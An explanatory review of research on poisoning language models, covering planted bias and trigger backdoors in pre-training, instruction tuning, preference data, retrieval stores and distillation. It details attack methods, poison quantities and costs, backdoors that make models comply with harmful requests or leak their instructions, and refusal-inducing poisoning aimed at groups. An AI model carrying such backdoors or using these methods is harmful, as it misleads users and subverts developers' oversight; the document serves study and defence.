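# Biased data in language models: deliberate poisoning and the transfer of bias between models

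## How data shapes a model's answers and where biased data can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The content of that text therefore considerably influences the model's answers.

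A bias is a systematic tilt in a model's answers towards or against a group, a product, a government or an opinion, whether or not anyone intended it. The tilt has to hold over many answers when compared with a reference model or an agreed standard. Data poisoning produces bias when someone deliberately places text in a model's training data, or in the documents the model looks up, to change its behaviour. Much bias is unintended. Editors at a state newspaper may praise their government for their own readers, and the praise may still tilt a model years later because a developer's software copied the articles while collecting training data. Training adjusts the weights in the same way in both cases, since the calculation uses only the words. Intent matters when defending a model, because a poisoner can rewrite a text until it passes a filter, while the newspaper's editors have no reason to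 try.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, invented a company named Gibble and planted recommendations for it in a model that summarises product reviews. In their illustration, a customer complains that thin glass broke and cut their feet. The model's summary reports the fault correctly, then suggests looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping". An invented name suits an experiment because an untouched model has practically no chance of producing it, so almost every appearance comes from the planted text. Political and social biases are harder to trace this way because an untouched model may already show them. The same recommendation could reach a shopper by several routes, and different people could plant it on each.

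### Pre-training on web text

A language model starts with random weights and gets most of its knowledge and general command of language from pre-training, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes this stage for a family of six open models. The team trained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual material, and four of the others on about 22 trillion. It then continued next-token prediction in a shorter stage, mid-training, on roughly 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens.

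Suppose many web pages praise Gibble. Each time the word "reliable" follows the name, training adjusts the weights so that "reliable" becomes a little more probable in that position. With enough repetition, the praise becomes part of what the model writes about shops. Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt this, but the page must still get through the developer's data cleaning. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model and its tests) lists the public internet among its data sources and deduplication and classification among its filters. Deduplication works against the crudest form of the attack, posting the same paragraph a thousand times.

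Some datasets have been cheaper to tamper with. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies of the content. The content at an address can change between the day the curators check it and the day a developer downloads it. They calculated that an attacker could have supplied 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for 60 dollars. Dataset builders also copy Wikipedia in periodic snapshots, so a false edit need only be present when the snapshot is taken, even if volunteers remove it soon afterwards. These results show that outsiders could add material to datasets at trivial cost. However, the 60-dollar figure applies to images, and whether a given amount of planted text changes a language model's answers is a separate question that requires experiments.

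### Instruction tuning and the poisoning rate

A model fresh from pre-training continues text well and follows instructions badly. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, in which they train it further on pairs of requests and good replies. It is one kind of fine-tuning, the general name for further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Training minimises a penalty, the loss, which for a request *x* and a reply made of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on is

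loss = − Σᵢ log *f*(*r*ᵢ | *x*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁)

where *f* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply, given the request and the tokens before it. The sum covers the reply alone. A poisoned pair can therefore contain a perfectly genuine customer review as its request, with the advertisement for Gibble sitting in the model answer.

Contractors write some of these pairs. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that companies buy instruction data from vendors, who hire thousands of remote workers with little supervision, and that a slightly biased reply can look like a difference in style. Their argument rests on how the industry is organised, not on a recorded incident, but the attack they describe requires little, since the attacker adds samples only once and doesn't know the model's design. People who upload public datasets have a similar opportunity to introduce bias. The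 K2 Team alone released 21.6 terabytes of training data, and a developer who downloads that much can hardly read all of it.

A simple formula describes the result of such an insertion. If *p* is the poisoning rate, the share of the dataset that the attacker supplied, then the model trains on the mixture

*D*(training) = *p* · *D*(poison) + (1 − *p*) · *D*(clean)

Each *D* is a distribution, meaning a source from which examples can be drawn. Each training example comes from the poison with probability *p* and from the clean data otherwise. For 25 poisoned samples in a set of 10,000, *p* is 25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Chaudhari and colleagues used this rate in an experiment in which a planted advertisement passed from one model to another.

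The overall poisoning rate can understate how much influence poisoned samples have on a narrow subject. Suppose all 25 poisoned samples are summaries of product reviews, but only 1% of the clean samples are. The clean set then has about 100 review summaries, so the attacker supplied 25 of the 125 samples for that task, or 20%.

The size of the training set also matters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning a pre-trained model into an assistant, has 9.01 million samples in its instruction-tuning set. Twenty-five poisoned samples would make up less than 0.0003% of that set, and an attacker would need about 22,500 to reach 0.25%. Applying a laboratory's percentage to a commercial model therefore requires first asking whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned samples or their absolute number.

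Many poisoning experiments rely on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on to them. The rank sets the add-on's size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-64 add-on has about 524,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

### Biases with and without a trigger

An attacker who can plant the Gibble advertisement still has to decide when it should appear. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the summaries look normal. Chaudhari and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work on "model spinning", which used trigger words to produce slanted text. Their method needs no secret phrase, and the advertisement appears in answers to ordinary requests.

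A backdoor is hard for a tester to find by chance, but it has no effect until someone puts the trigger into the conversation. An untriggered bias reaches every customer who asks the relevant kind of question, but a tester who asks that kind of question will see it too. In practice the distinction is less sharp. A bias confined to review summaries has no trigger in the strict sense, yet an auditor who tests the model only on history and algebra won't find it. The range of questions an audit covers may matter more than whether the bias is classified as a backdoor.

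### Preference training

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers also train on judgements about which of several replies is better. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly. Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected replies.

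When people rate a model's answers, a poisoner can bias the model without writing any text. A rater who regularly picks the summary that mentions Gibble over an equally good one that does not would push the model in the same direction as a contractor who wrote an advertisement for it. According to Anthropic's system card, paid crowd workers carry out preference selection for its models. In *Rufus-Air*, reinforcement learning from human feedback is the last of eight stages and covers open-ended quality, where no strict automatic check exists. Product advice is open-ended in this way. Raters have less influence in mathematics and programming, because developers can reward the model for answers that a checker confirms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

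### Retrieval at the time of the question

The routes so far take effect only after a training run changes the model's weights, but retrieval-augmented generation affects answers through the model's input. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store, for passages that seem relevant. It adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates its answer from both. The store may be a company's own files, a shop's customer reviews or the open web.

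For a shopping assistant of this kind, the Gibble campaign consists of posting reviews. A slanted review can influence answers as soon as the search software indexes it, without any training run, and its influence normally ends when someone deletes it. If the model answers from five retrieved passages and one is planted, a fifth of its evidence comes from the attacker, however many millions of honest documents the store contains. The attacker's difficulty is ranking rather than quantity, since a passage that the search does not fetch has no effect. On the open web, the people who can plant passages are again publishers and wiki editors, while inside a company they may include any employee with permission to upload a file.

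### Training on another model's output

The last route is through another model that already has the bias. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

Text distillation uses only the words. The teacher answers a large set of requests, and the student trains on those answers with the same loss as in instruction tuning, as though a person had written them. Logit distillation (a logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability) also uses the teacher's probabilities for the *k* most likely tokens at each position. In its simplest form the loss becomes

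loss = − Σᵢ Σⱼ *P*(*r*ᵢⱼ) log *f*(*r*ᵢⱼ | *x*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁)

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the teacher's *j*-th most likely token at position *i*, *P* is the teacher's probability for it and *f* is the student's.

Suppose that, partway through a summary, the teacher gives the next word a 40% probability of being "another" and a 35% probability of being "Gibble", then writes "another". Text distillation trains the student only on the chosen word, while logit distillation also trains it on the 35% for "Gibble". The student then becomes more likely to mention the brand, even though the brand never appears in the teacher's reply. Outsiders often have only the text to work with, because many commercial services return few or no probabilities.

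Distillation is one source of synthetic data, which is training data that a model wrote. Developers now use synthetic data at every stage of training. About 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model for which about 80% of the 1.15 trillion mid-training tokens were synthetic, some of them produced with other groups' open models. Instruction-tuning data is "mostly synthetic", according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that developers tend to regard synthetic data as cleaner and easier to control than raw web text, but argue that depending on it opens a hidden route for attack. A company's model could learn the advertisement from a teacher model that had it, even if the company never dealt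 with the dishonest contractor or downloaded a page about Gibble.

Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found the practice well established in Chinese industry. Developers can train a student model with relatively few of the teacher's answers. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from Alibaba.

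In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale and to the evasion of access rules. Within a day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the Chinese ministry's spokesperson rejected the charge as having no basis in fact or law, called distillation a "common practice" among developers worldwide, and said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in July.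 The two governments disagree about who took what and whether they had the right to, but neither disputes the point that matters for the spread of bias, which is that models in both countries learn from other companies' models.

The agencies' advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect that a customer is distilling their models. The stated aim is to make the copied material less valuable, not to add commercial or political bias. But a company that can alter responses this way could in principle also bias what the student model learns, and the student's developers would see only the altered answers.

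## Experiments that insert biased text into training data

Researchers can measure how biased text affects a model by adding a known amount to the training data and comparing the trained model's answers with those of a similar model trained without it. Because they control the rest of the training, they can attribute differences to the biased text more confidently than someone auditing a finished chatbot can. But their results also depend a good deal on which model they choose, how much biased text they add, and how they test the model.

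### Early attacks with trigger words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, in *Spinning Language Models* (2021), trained models to slant their output whenever the input contained a word of the attacker's choice. A summariser attacked this way still summarises an article that contains the word, but in a flattering tone. The model is trained on its ordinary task and also to produce output that a separate component, such as a sentiment classifier, scores the way the attacker wants. The models largely kept their standard quality scores in text generation, summarisation and translation. The attacker has to control the training procedure, which is not possible for someone who can only publish a web page or submit examples.

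In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) assumed only that the attacker could contribute training examples. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an open model, on ten datasets of about 500 samples each, for tasks such as deciding whether a review is favourable or a comment is abusive. They put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples mentioning James Bond into five of the ten datasets. In the main experiment, these were hostile texts labelled as favourable. They then tested the models on unfavourable texts about Bond from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights labelled nearly all of these texts as favourable, and its accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. Wan and colleagues also report that 100 examples can make a model consistently treat any text that mentions an arbitrary phrase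 as negative.

The bias spread from the poisoned tasks to tasks that the attacker had not poisoned, but the observed change was in the labels the model assigned. A model that labels threats against Bond fans as harmless would moderate content poorly, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would also recommend a Bond film.

### Beliefs planted during pre-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned pre-training data and checked whether the effects survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from the dataset behind OLMo, an open model family. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Three of their four attacks used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful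 requests. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger.

To test belief manipulation, the team chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the areas of Texas and California. They picked the favoured product at random, and for the factual comparisons they always planted the wrong answer. They generated 50 questions for each pair, put 40 into the training data as short dialogues with the planted answer, and kept 10 for testing. After pre-training, every model went through instruction tuning and then direct preference optimisation on clean data.

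The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave a higher probability to the planted claim, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson", than to the same sentence with the names swapped. After both later stages, poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned ones did, for both products and facts. A 7-billion-weight model also wrote, in its own words, that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave made-up areas for both.

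This experiment is the closest to the Gibble campaign, and it shows that clean assistant training need not remove a planted preference. However, it used a lot of biased text. One hundred pairs with 40 training questions each make 4,000 questions, so a budget of 100 million tokens allows 25,000 tokens per question. If each exchange takes a few dozen tokens, as the published examples do, the model must have been trained on each one hundreds of times. The dialogues also imitated a chatbot's conversations, so they influence a model's answers more strongly than an ordinary web page praising a printer would. The test questions covered the same pairs in new wording, so the results don't show whether a preference for HP's printers spread to its laptops.

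The attack that aimed at harmful requests did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The later training may also have mattered, because safety examples teach models to refuse harmful requests, whereas few general-purpose examples compare HP with Epson. If so, a commercial preference may outlast a more dangerous backdoor because less of the later training contradicts it.

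### False medical text

Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of poisoned data in medicine, where errors can injure people. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* article, describes a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, identifies the dataset as the Pile and says the planted articles were written by AI. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the central result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The attack took about 2,000 articles, and the team had generated 150,000 in a day.

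TechSpot reports that poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted, and that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information even at the 0.001% dose. That figure includes errors an unpoisoned model would also make, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, specifies that the increase occurred in responses to adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to bring out bad answers. A patient asking an ordinary question might see a smaller effect. The poisoned models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have had no warning. The team's remedy was a filter that checks answers against a medical knowledge graph.

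Both of these experiments put the false text into a model's initial training data. Developers also update finished models by continuing pre-training on new text, and *Layer of Truth* (2025) treats it as an open question whether repeated misinformation at that stage can overwrite facts a model has already learned. Other researchers have continued pre-training models on Chinese state media and measured the effect on the models' political answers.

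### Political slant in instruction data

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) planted a general political leaning in training data. They assembled about 6,000 requests for opinions on six subjects: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, without naming the leaning. The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 request-answer pairs, all from one subject and one side.

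To measure the result, GPT-4 classified the models' answers as left, right or neutral, and the team calculated

*S* = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

so that *S* runs from −1 to 1. A model with 60% left-leaning, 30% neutral and 10% right-leaning answers scores −0.5. Both models leaned left on most subjects before the fine-tuning. Right-leaning data moved some scores by nearly 2, almost the whole length of the scale, with GPT-3.5 moving further than Llama.

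The slant also spread between subjects. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race, even though the researchers had removed training requests that touched on other subjects. In smaller tests on Llama, 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality brought its scores on race and the economy close to −1. But 100 right-leaning answers barely moved its neutral position on immigration, so the effect was harder to produce in some directions than in others.

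GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have recognised a style it associated with one party. Chen and colleagues checked for this with the Political Compass, a published 62-question questionnaire, using the questionnaire's own scoring and a different model as the grader. The shifts went in the same direction. A larger limitation is that the prompt used to collect answers asked for a response with a distinct political ideology, so *S* measures which position a model takes when told to take one. An assistant that normally sets out several views might show much less of the slant in everyday use.

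Newer work suggests that the basic finding holds beyond those two models and a simple left–right scale. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 towards positions ranging from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right. Their tasks included ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and interpreting bills before Congress. Fine-tuning moved the models considerably closer to the intended positions, while explicit instructions in the prompt made only a minor difference.

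### Refusal as a form of bias

A model can disadvantage a group by refusing to help, even if it writes nothing biased. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) redirected that training towards harmless subjects: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The team trained a rank-32 LoRA add-on on each set of 10,000 samples, most of which were ordinary instructions.

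They measured bias by the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups' chances of a favourable outcome:

ΔDP = | *P*(favourable outcome, group A) − *P*(favourable outcome, group B) |

In this experiment, a favourable outcome is a helpful answer. With poison at 12% of the data, Llama-2-7B refused 90.5% of requests on the targeted subjects and about 2% of unrelated ones. With poison at 2% (200 samples), it refused 68% of requests on the targeted subjects. A narrower subject required even less poison. When the target was the Democratic Party only on healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data (20 samples) produced 73% refusals. These sample counts are small, but the main experiments went through the training set 100 times, far more often than most developers would.

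Two applications show how refusals could lead to discrimination. The team took a poisoned Llama-7B model and fine-tuned it on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, following the method used for ChatDoctor, an open medical assistant. With an original poisoning rate of 1%, the resulting assistant refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and hardly any of the same questions from others. In a recruitment system, a model first summarised each CV and then judged the candidate. At the same poisoning rate, it rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, compared with 2% when the same CVs named another university. It rejected these candidates because it had refused to summarise their CVs, and so had no qualifications to judge.

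Further training weakened the bias without removing it. After 150 passes through 1,000 samples about cricket, Al Mamun and colleagues still found refusal rates of 19% to 27%, depending on the target. The attack also evaded several existing methods for detecting poisoned models. But their main scenario is easy for the attacker, who trains the add-on privately and uploads it for others to download. A dishonest contractor supplying samples to a company could not choose the number of passes or discard an unsuccessful run.

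### Number or share

Some of the K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion tokens. If an attacker had to poison a fixed 0.1% of that data, they would need 22 billion poisoned tokens. If success depended instead on the number of poisoned documents, a few hundred or a few thousand might be enough.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of clean text per weight, so larger models got proportionally more. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean data.

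They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern appeared when the team taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack.

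| Experiment | Amount of poison | Share of the training data | What sets off the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 examples | about 2% | a chosen name |
| Zhang and colleagues, beliefs | about 100 million tokens | 0.1% | a question about the subject |
| Alber and colleagues | about 2,000 articles | 0.001% | a medical question |
| Chen and colleagues, mixed data | 1,000 pairs | about 2% | a political question |
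| Al Mamun and colleagues | 200 samples | 2% | a targeted group or subject |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% | a trigger phrase |

Souly and colleagues planted triggered behaviour, and there is good reason to doubt that their number applies to opinions. Clean text almost never contains an artificial trigger phrase, so even a billion extra clean documents would not show the model another way to respond to it, and the planted association would stay largely intact. But clean text does discuss familiar subjects, and some of it will contradict a planted opinion. Every honest review of HP printers, for example, trains the model on the same subject as the poison, and some of those reviews will favour Epson.

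On this reasoning, poison should be measured as a share of the text about its subject. Two hundred and fifty pages could be almost everything written about Gibble, so the result for triggers might carry over quite well. The same number of pages about a large political party would be a tiny fraction of the millions that exist. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They found large shifts whether they mixed their 1,000 slanted pairs with 10,000 or 52,000 general instructions, which contained little political argument to oppose the slant.

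None of the opinion experiments shows whether the effect of slanted texts depends on their number or on their share of the data, because none kept the number fixed while varying the amount of honest text on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so number and share always changed together. Alber and colleagues assumed that share decides when they estimated, as TechSpot reports, that an attack on Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, which is 20 times the poison for 20 times the data. Even that would cost under 100 dollars, so the question matters less for text that a machine can write than for text that people must write. In one experiment on hidden bias, where the poison never mentions its subject, share mattered more than number. A single threshold for all kinds of poisoning therefore seems unlikely.

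### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened the poison or had no effect on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made weak poison work. In one, the poison was 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and the answer is an American bird name no longer in use. Earlier research had found that training on such names can lead a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. Qwen3-8B, trained on these examples alone, did so only 8.1% of the time when the prompt included the name Michael. The team then added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

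They got a clearer result with lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. None of the lists contained a German word. Training a student model on 5,000 of these lists, all addressed to a user named Michael, produced no German answers. When the team added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

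Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can tie the odd behaviour to either. It tends to tie it to the task, which is much the larger part of the input. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task, and the behaviour stays out of sight. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule the task out, leaving only the name. A simple regression model expresses the idea:

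*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c* / *n*(poison) + *c* / (*a* + *q* · *n*(clean))]

*L* is the fraction of the planted trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present, and each *n* is a number of examples. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%. The formula reproduces the pattern of the measured results, 0% and 72%, but the closeness of the numbers is weaker evidence than it looks because the constants were chosen freely.

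The number of poisoned examples still mattered, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 even with 100,000 clean ones. But the same share of poisoned examples could produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one. When the team fixed the total at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A developer who tests a contractor's batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

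These experiments planted a language, a persona and broader misbehaviour, and no one has shown the same effect for a political or commercial opinion. Al Mamun and colleagues used contrast in a similar way, though. They paired refused requests about men with helpful answers to the same requests about women or non-binary people, so that the model would connect the refusal with the group instead of the question. Honest data can supply such contrasts by accident. If a company's data has normal answers about most products and a few poisoned answers about one, the normal answers provide the contrast.

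### The gap between these experiments and commercial training

The largest model in any of these pre-training experiments had 13 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens, about one eighty-fifth of the 22 trillion used for some K2-Horizon models. Zhang and colleagues stopped training after about 5% of OLMo's full dataset, and their 7-billion-weight model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. Larger models may be no safer, since Wan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found them easier to bias, though Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for beliefs. The effect of longer training is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted the poison. They did not test whether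 any of their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Nearly all these researchers also put the poison directly into the model's training data. A real attacker must first get a developer to collect the text and keep it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone who timed edits to Wikipedia's snapshots could control up to 0.27% of OLMo's data. But Wikipedia supplies only 4.3% of that data, so reaching their 0.1% dose would mean replacing about one in every 43 Wikipedia tokens, which would be hard to do unnoticed. They argue that belief manipulation would pass most filters because it consists of ordinary English, but they did not run the filters. Deduplication might remove much of their poison if the same short exchanges were repeated as often as the arithmetic suggests. A patient attacker could vary the wording to avoid this, but nobody knows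 how much of the effect would remain.

Developers could get the missing evidence by planting harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in a large commercial training run, then checking which ones still work in the finished assistant, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

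## Experiments that place biased documents where a model looks things up

Researchers have also planted documents in the collections that models search, where the documents can affect a model's answers without the model being trained on them. They first tested this with false answers to factual questions, which are easy to score. They later tested it with opinions, which are harder to score but closer to what people usually mean by bias.

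### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Most of the systems in these experiments search with a dense retriever, a small model that turns the question *q* and every passage *d* into lists of numbers called embeddings, *E*(*q*) and *E*(*d*). Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software scores each passage, often by

sim(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) ÷ (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*d*)‖)

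and gives the model the *k* passages with the highest scores. In these experiments *k* was usually three or five.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. Under the retrieval condition, the planted passage must be among those *k*. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when it has the passage in front of it. For one planted passage,

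*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(model follows it, given that it is retrieved)

Suppose a planted review of Gibble reaches the top five for 60% of questions about where to buy drinking glasses, and the model recommends Gibble in 48% of those cases. The attack succeeds for 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288, or about 29% of questions. A review that always reached the top five but led the model to recommend Gibble only 3% of the time would succeed for 3% of questions.

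The 60% is invented, but the other two rates come from Zou and colleagues. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the model gave the false answer 48% of the time. Planted texts that only repeated the question were retrieved in every search, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. When passages were written to support the false answer but not tailored to the search, the retriever found only 48% of them in one store, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 69%. In another store such passages ranked well anyway, so a false passage that is merely on topic may sometimes be enough.

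The success rate also rose with the number of planted passages among the five, from 48% with one to 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. An attacker therefore benefits from planting several passages, because more of them are likely to reach the model and each one that does leaves less room for genuine text.

### False answers to factual questions

For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues used three stores containing 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. They chose 100 questions with definite answers for each store. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question and five short passages supporting it. The simulated attacker could not see the store or query the retriever or the model. When Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of them, respectively. Across eight models, including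 GPT-4, every success rate was at least 88%. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 94% to 100%.

Although the five planted passages were only about 0.0002% of the smallest store, they made up about 96% of the passages that the model received. When the team retrieved 50 passages instead of five, only about a tenth were planted, and the attack's success rate in one store fell to 41%. The attack was also less successful against an agent, a model that plans its own searches, with rates of 52% to 72%, possibly because an attacker can't easily predict an agent's searches.

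These rates count an attack as successful if the planted answer appears anywhere in the reply. One GPT-4 reply counted as a success even though it said John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. Checking the replies by hand lowered GPT-4's rate in the first store from 97% to 92%. Distinguishing mention from endorsement matters more for opinions, because a balanced answer has to mention both sides. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) score mention and endorsement separately and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

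### Slanted answers to contested questions

Contested questions have no agreed answer, so researchers measure how far a reply's stance shifts. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 30 subjects from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, and a store of about 500,000 documents. For each subject, they took three to ten documents that already supported the side they wanted and added a short text to each to raise its search ranking, but wrote no new arguments. To learn what would rank well, they got the system to output the passages it had retrieved, then trained a model on them to imitate its retriever.

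Another model classified each reply as opposing, neutral or supporting. An attack counted as successful if the reply moved towards the chosen side, even if only from opposing to neutral. With Llama-3-8B and the widely used retriever Contriever, this happened for 16 of the 30 subjects (53%) in each direction. *FlippedRAG* also reports 63% for the supporting direction in a second comparison, apparently in the same setting, so "roughly half" is a safer summary than either figure. With a newer retriever, the rates were 30% and 40%. When the team asked the same questions twice with an untouched store, only 7% to 10% of replies moved, so chance explains little of the effect.

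In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to slant answers to many questions about the same subject. For each subject, they edited five documents to rank highly for varied questions, such as whether binge-watching is addictive or relaxing. They scored replies from 0 (opposing) to 2 (supporting) and report an average change of about 0.5. Their measure ignores the direction of a change, so it also counts random variation, and replies changed by about 0.24 even when no documents had been edited. The attack itself therefore accounts for about 0.25, equivalent to one reply in four moving one step, such as from neutral to supporting.

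Both teams also tested whether slanted replies affect people. Gong and colleagues divided 54 students into two equal groups, one using a clean system and the other a poisoned one. Average support for vegetarianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 in the poisoned group and 0.45 in the clean group. Support for colonising space, which the attack opposed, was 0.59 in the poisoned group and 0.76 in the clean group. In the *FlippedRAG* study, Chen and colleagues found differences in the intended direction on three other subjects. The largest was on medical aid in dying, where average support was 2.66 out of 7 in the poisoned group and 4.70 in the control group. These differences are substantial for a few exchanges with a chatbot, but the groups were small and the studies don't show how long the effect lasted.

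### Passages that are true but one-sided

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, simulated an attacker who cannot see or edit the store and can only publish new pages. They had a model write factually correct passages that argued one side of a question. Their main store held 4,662 Wikipedia pages relevant to 452 contested questions. They planted one, five or ten passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each question.

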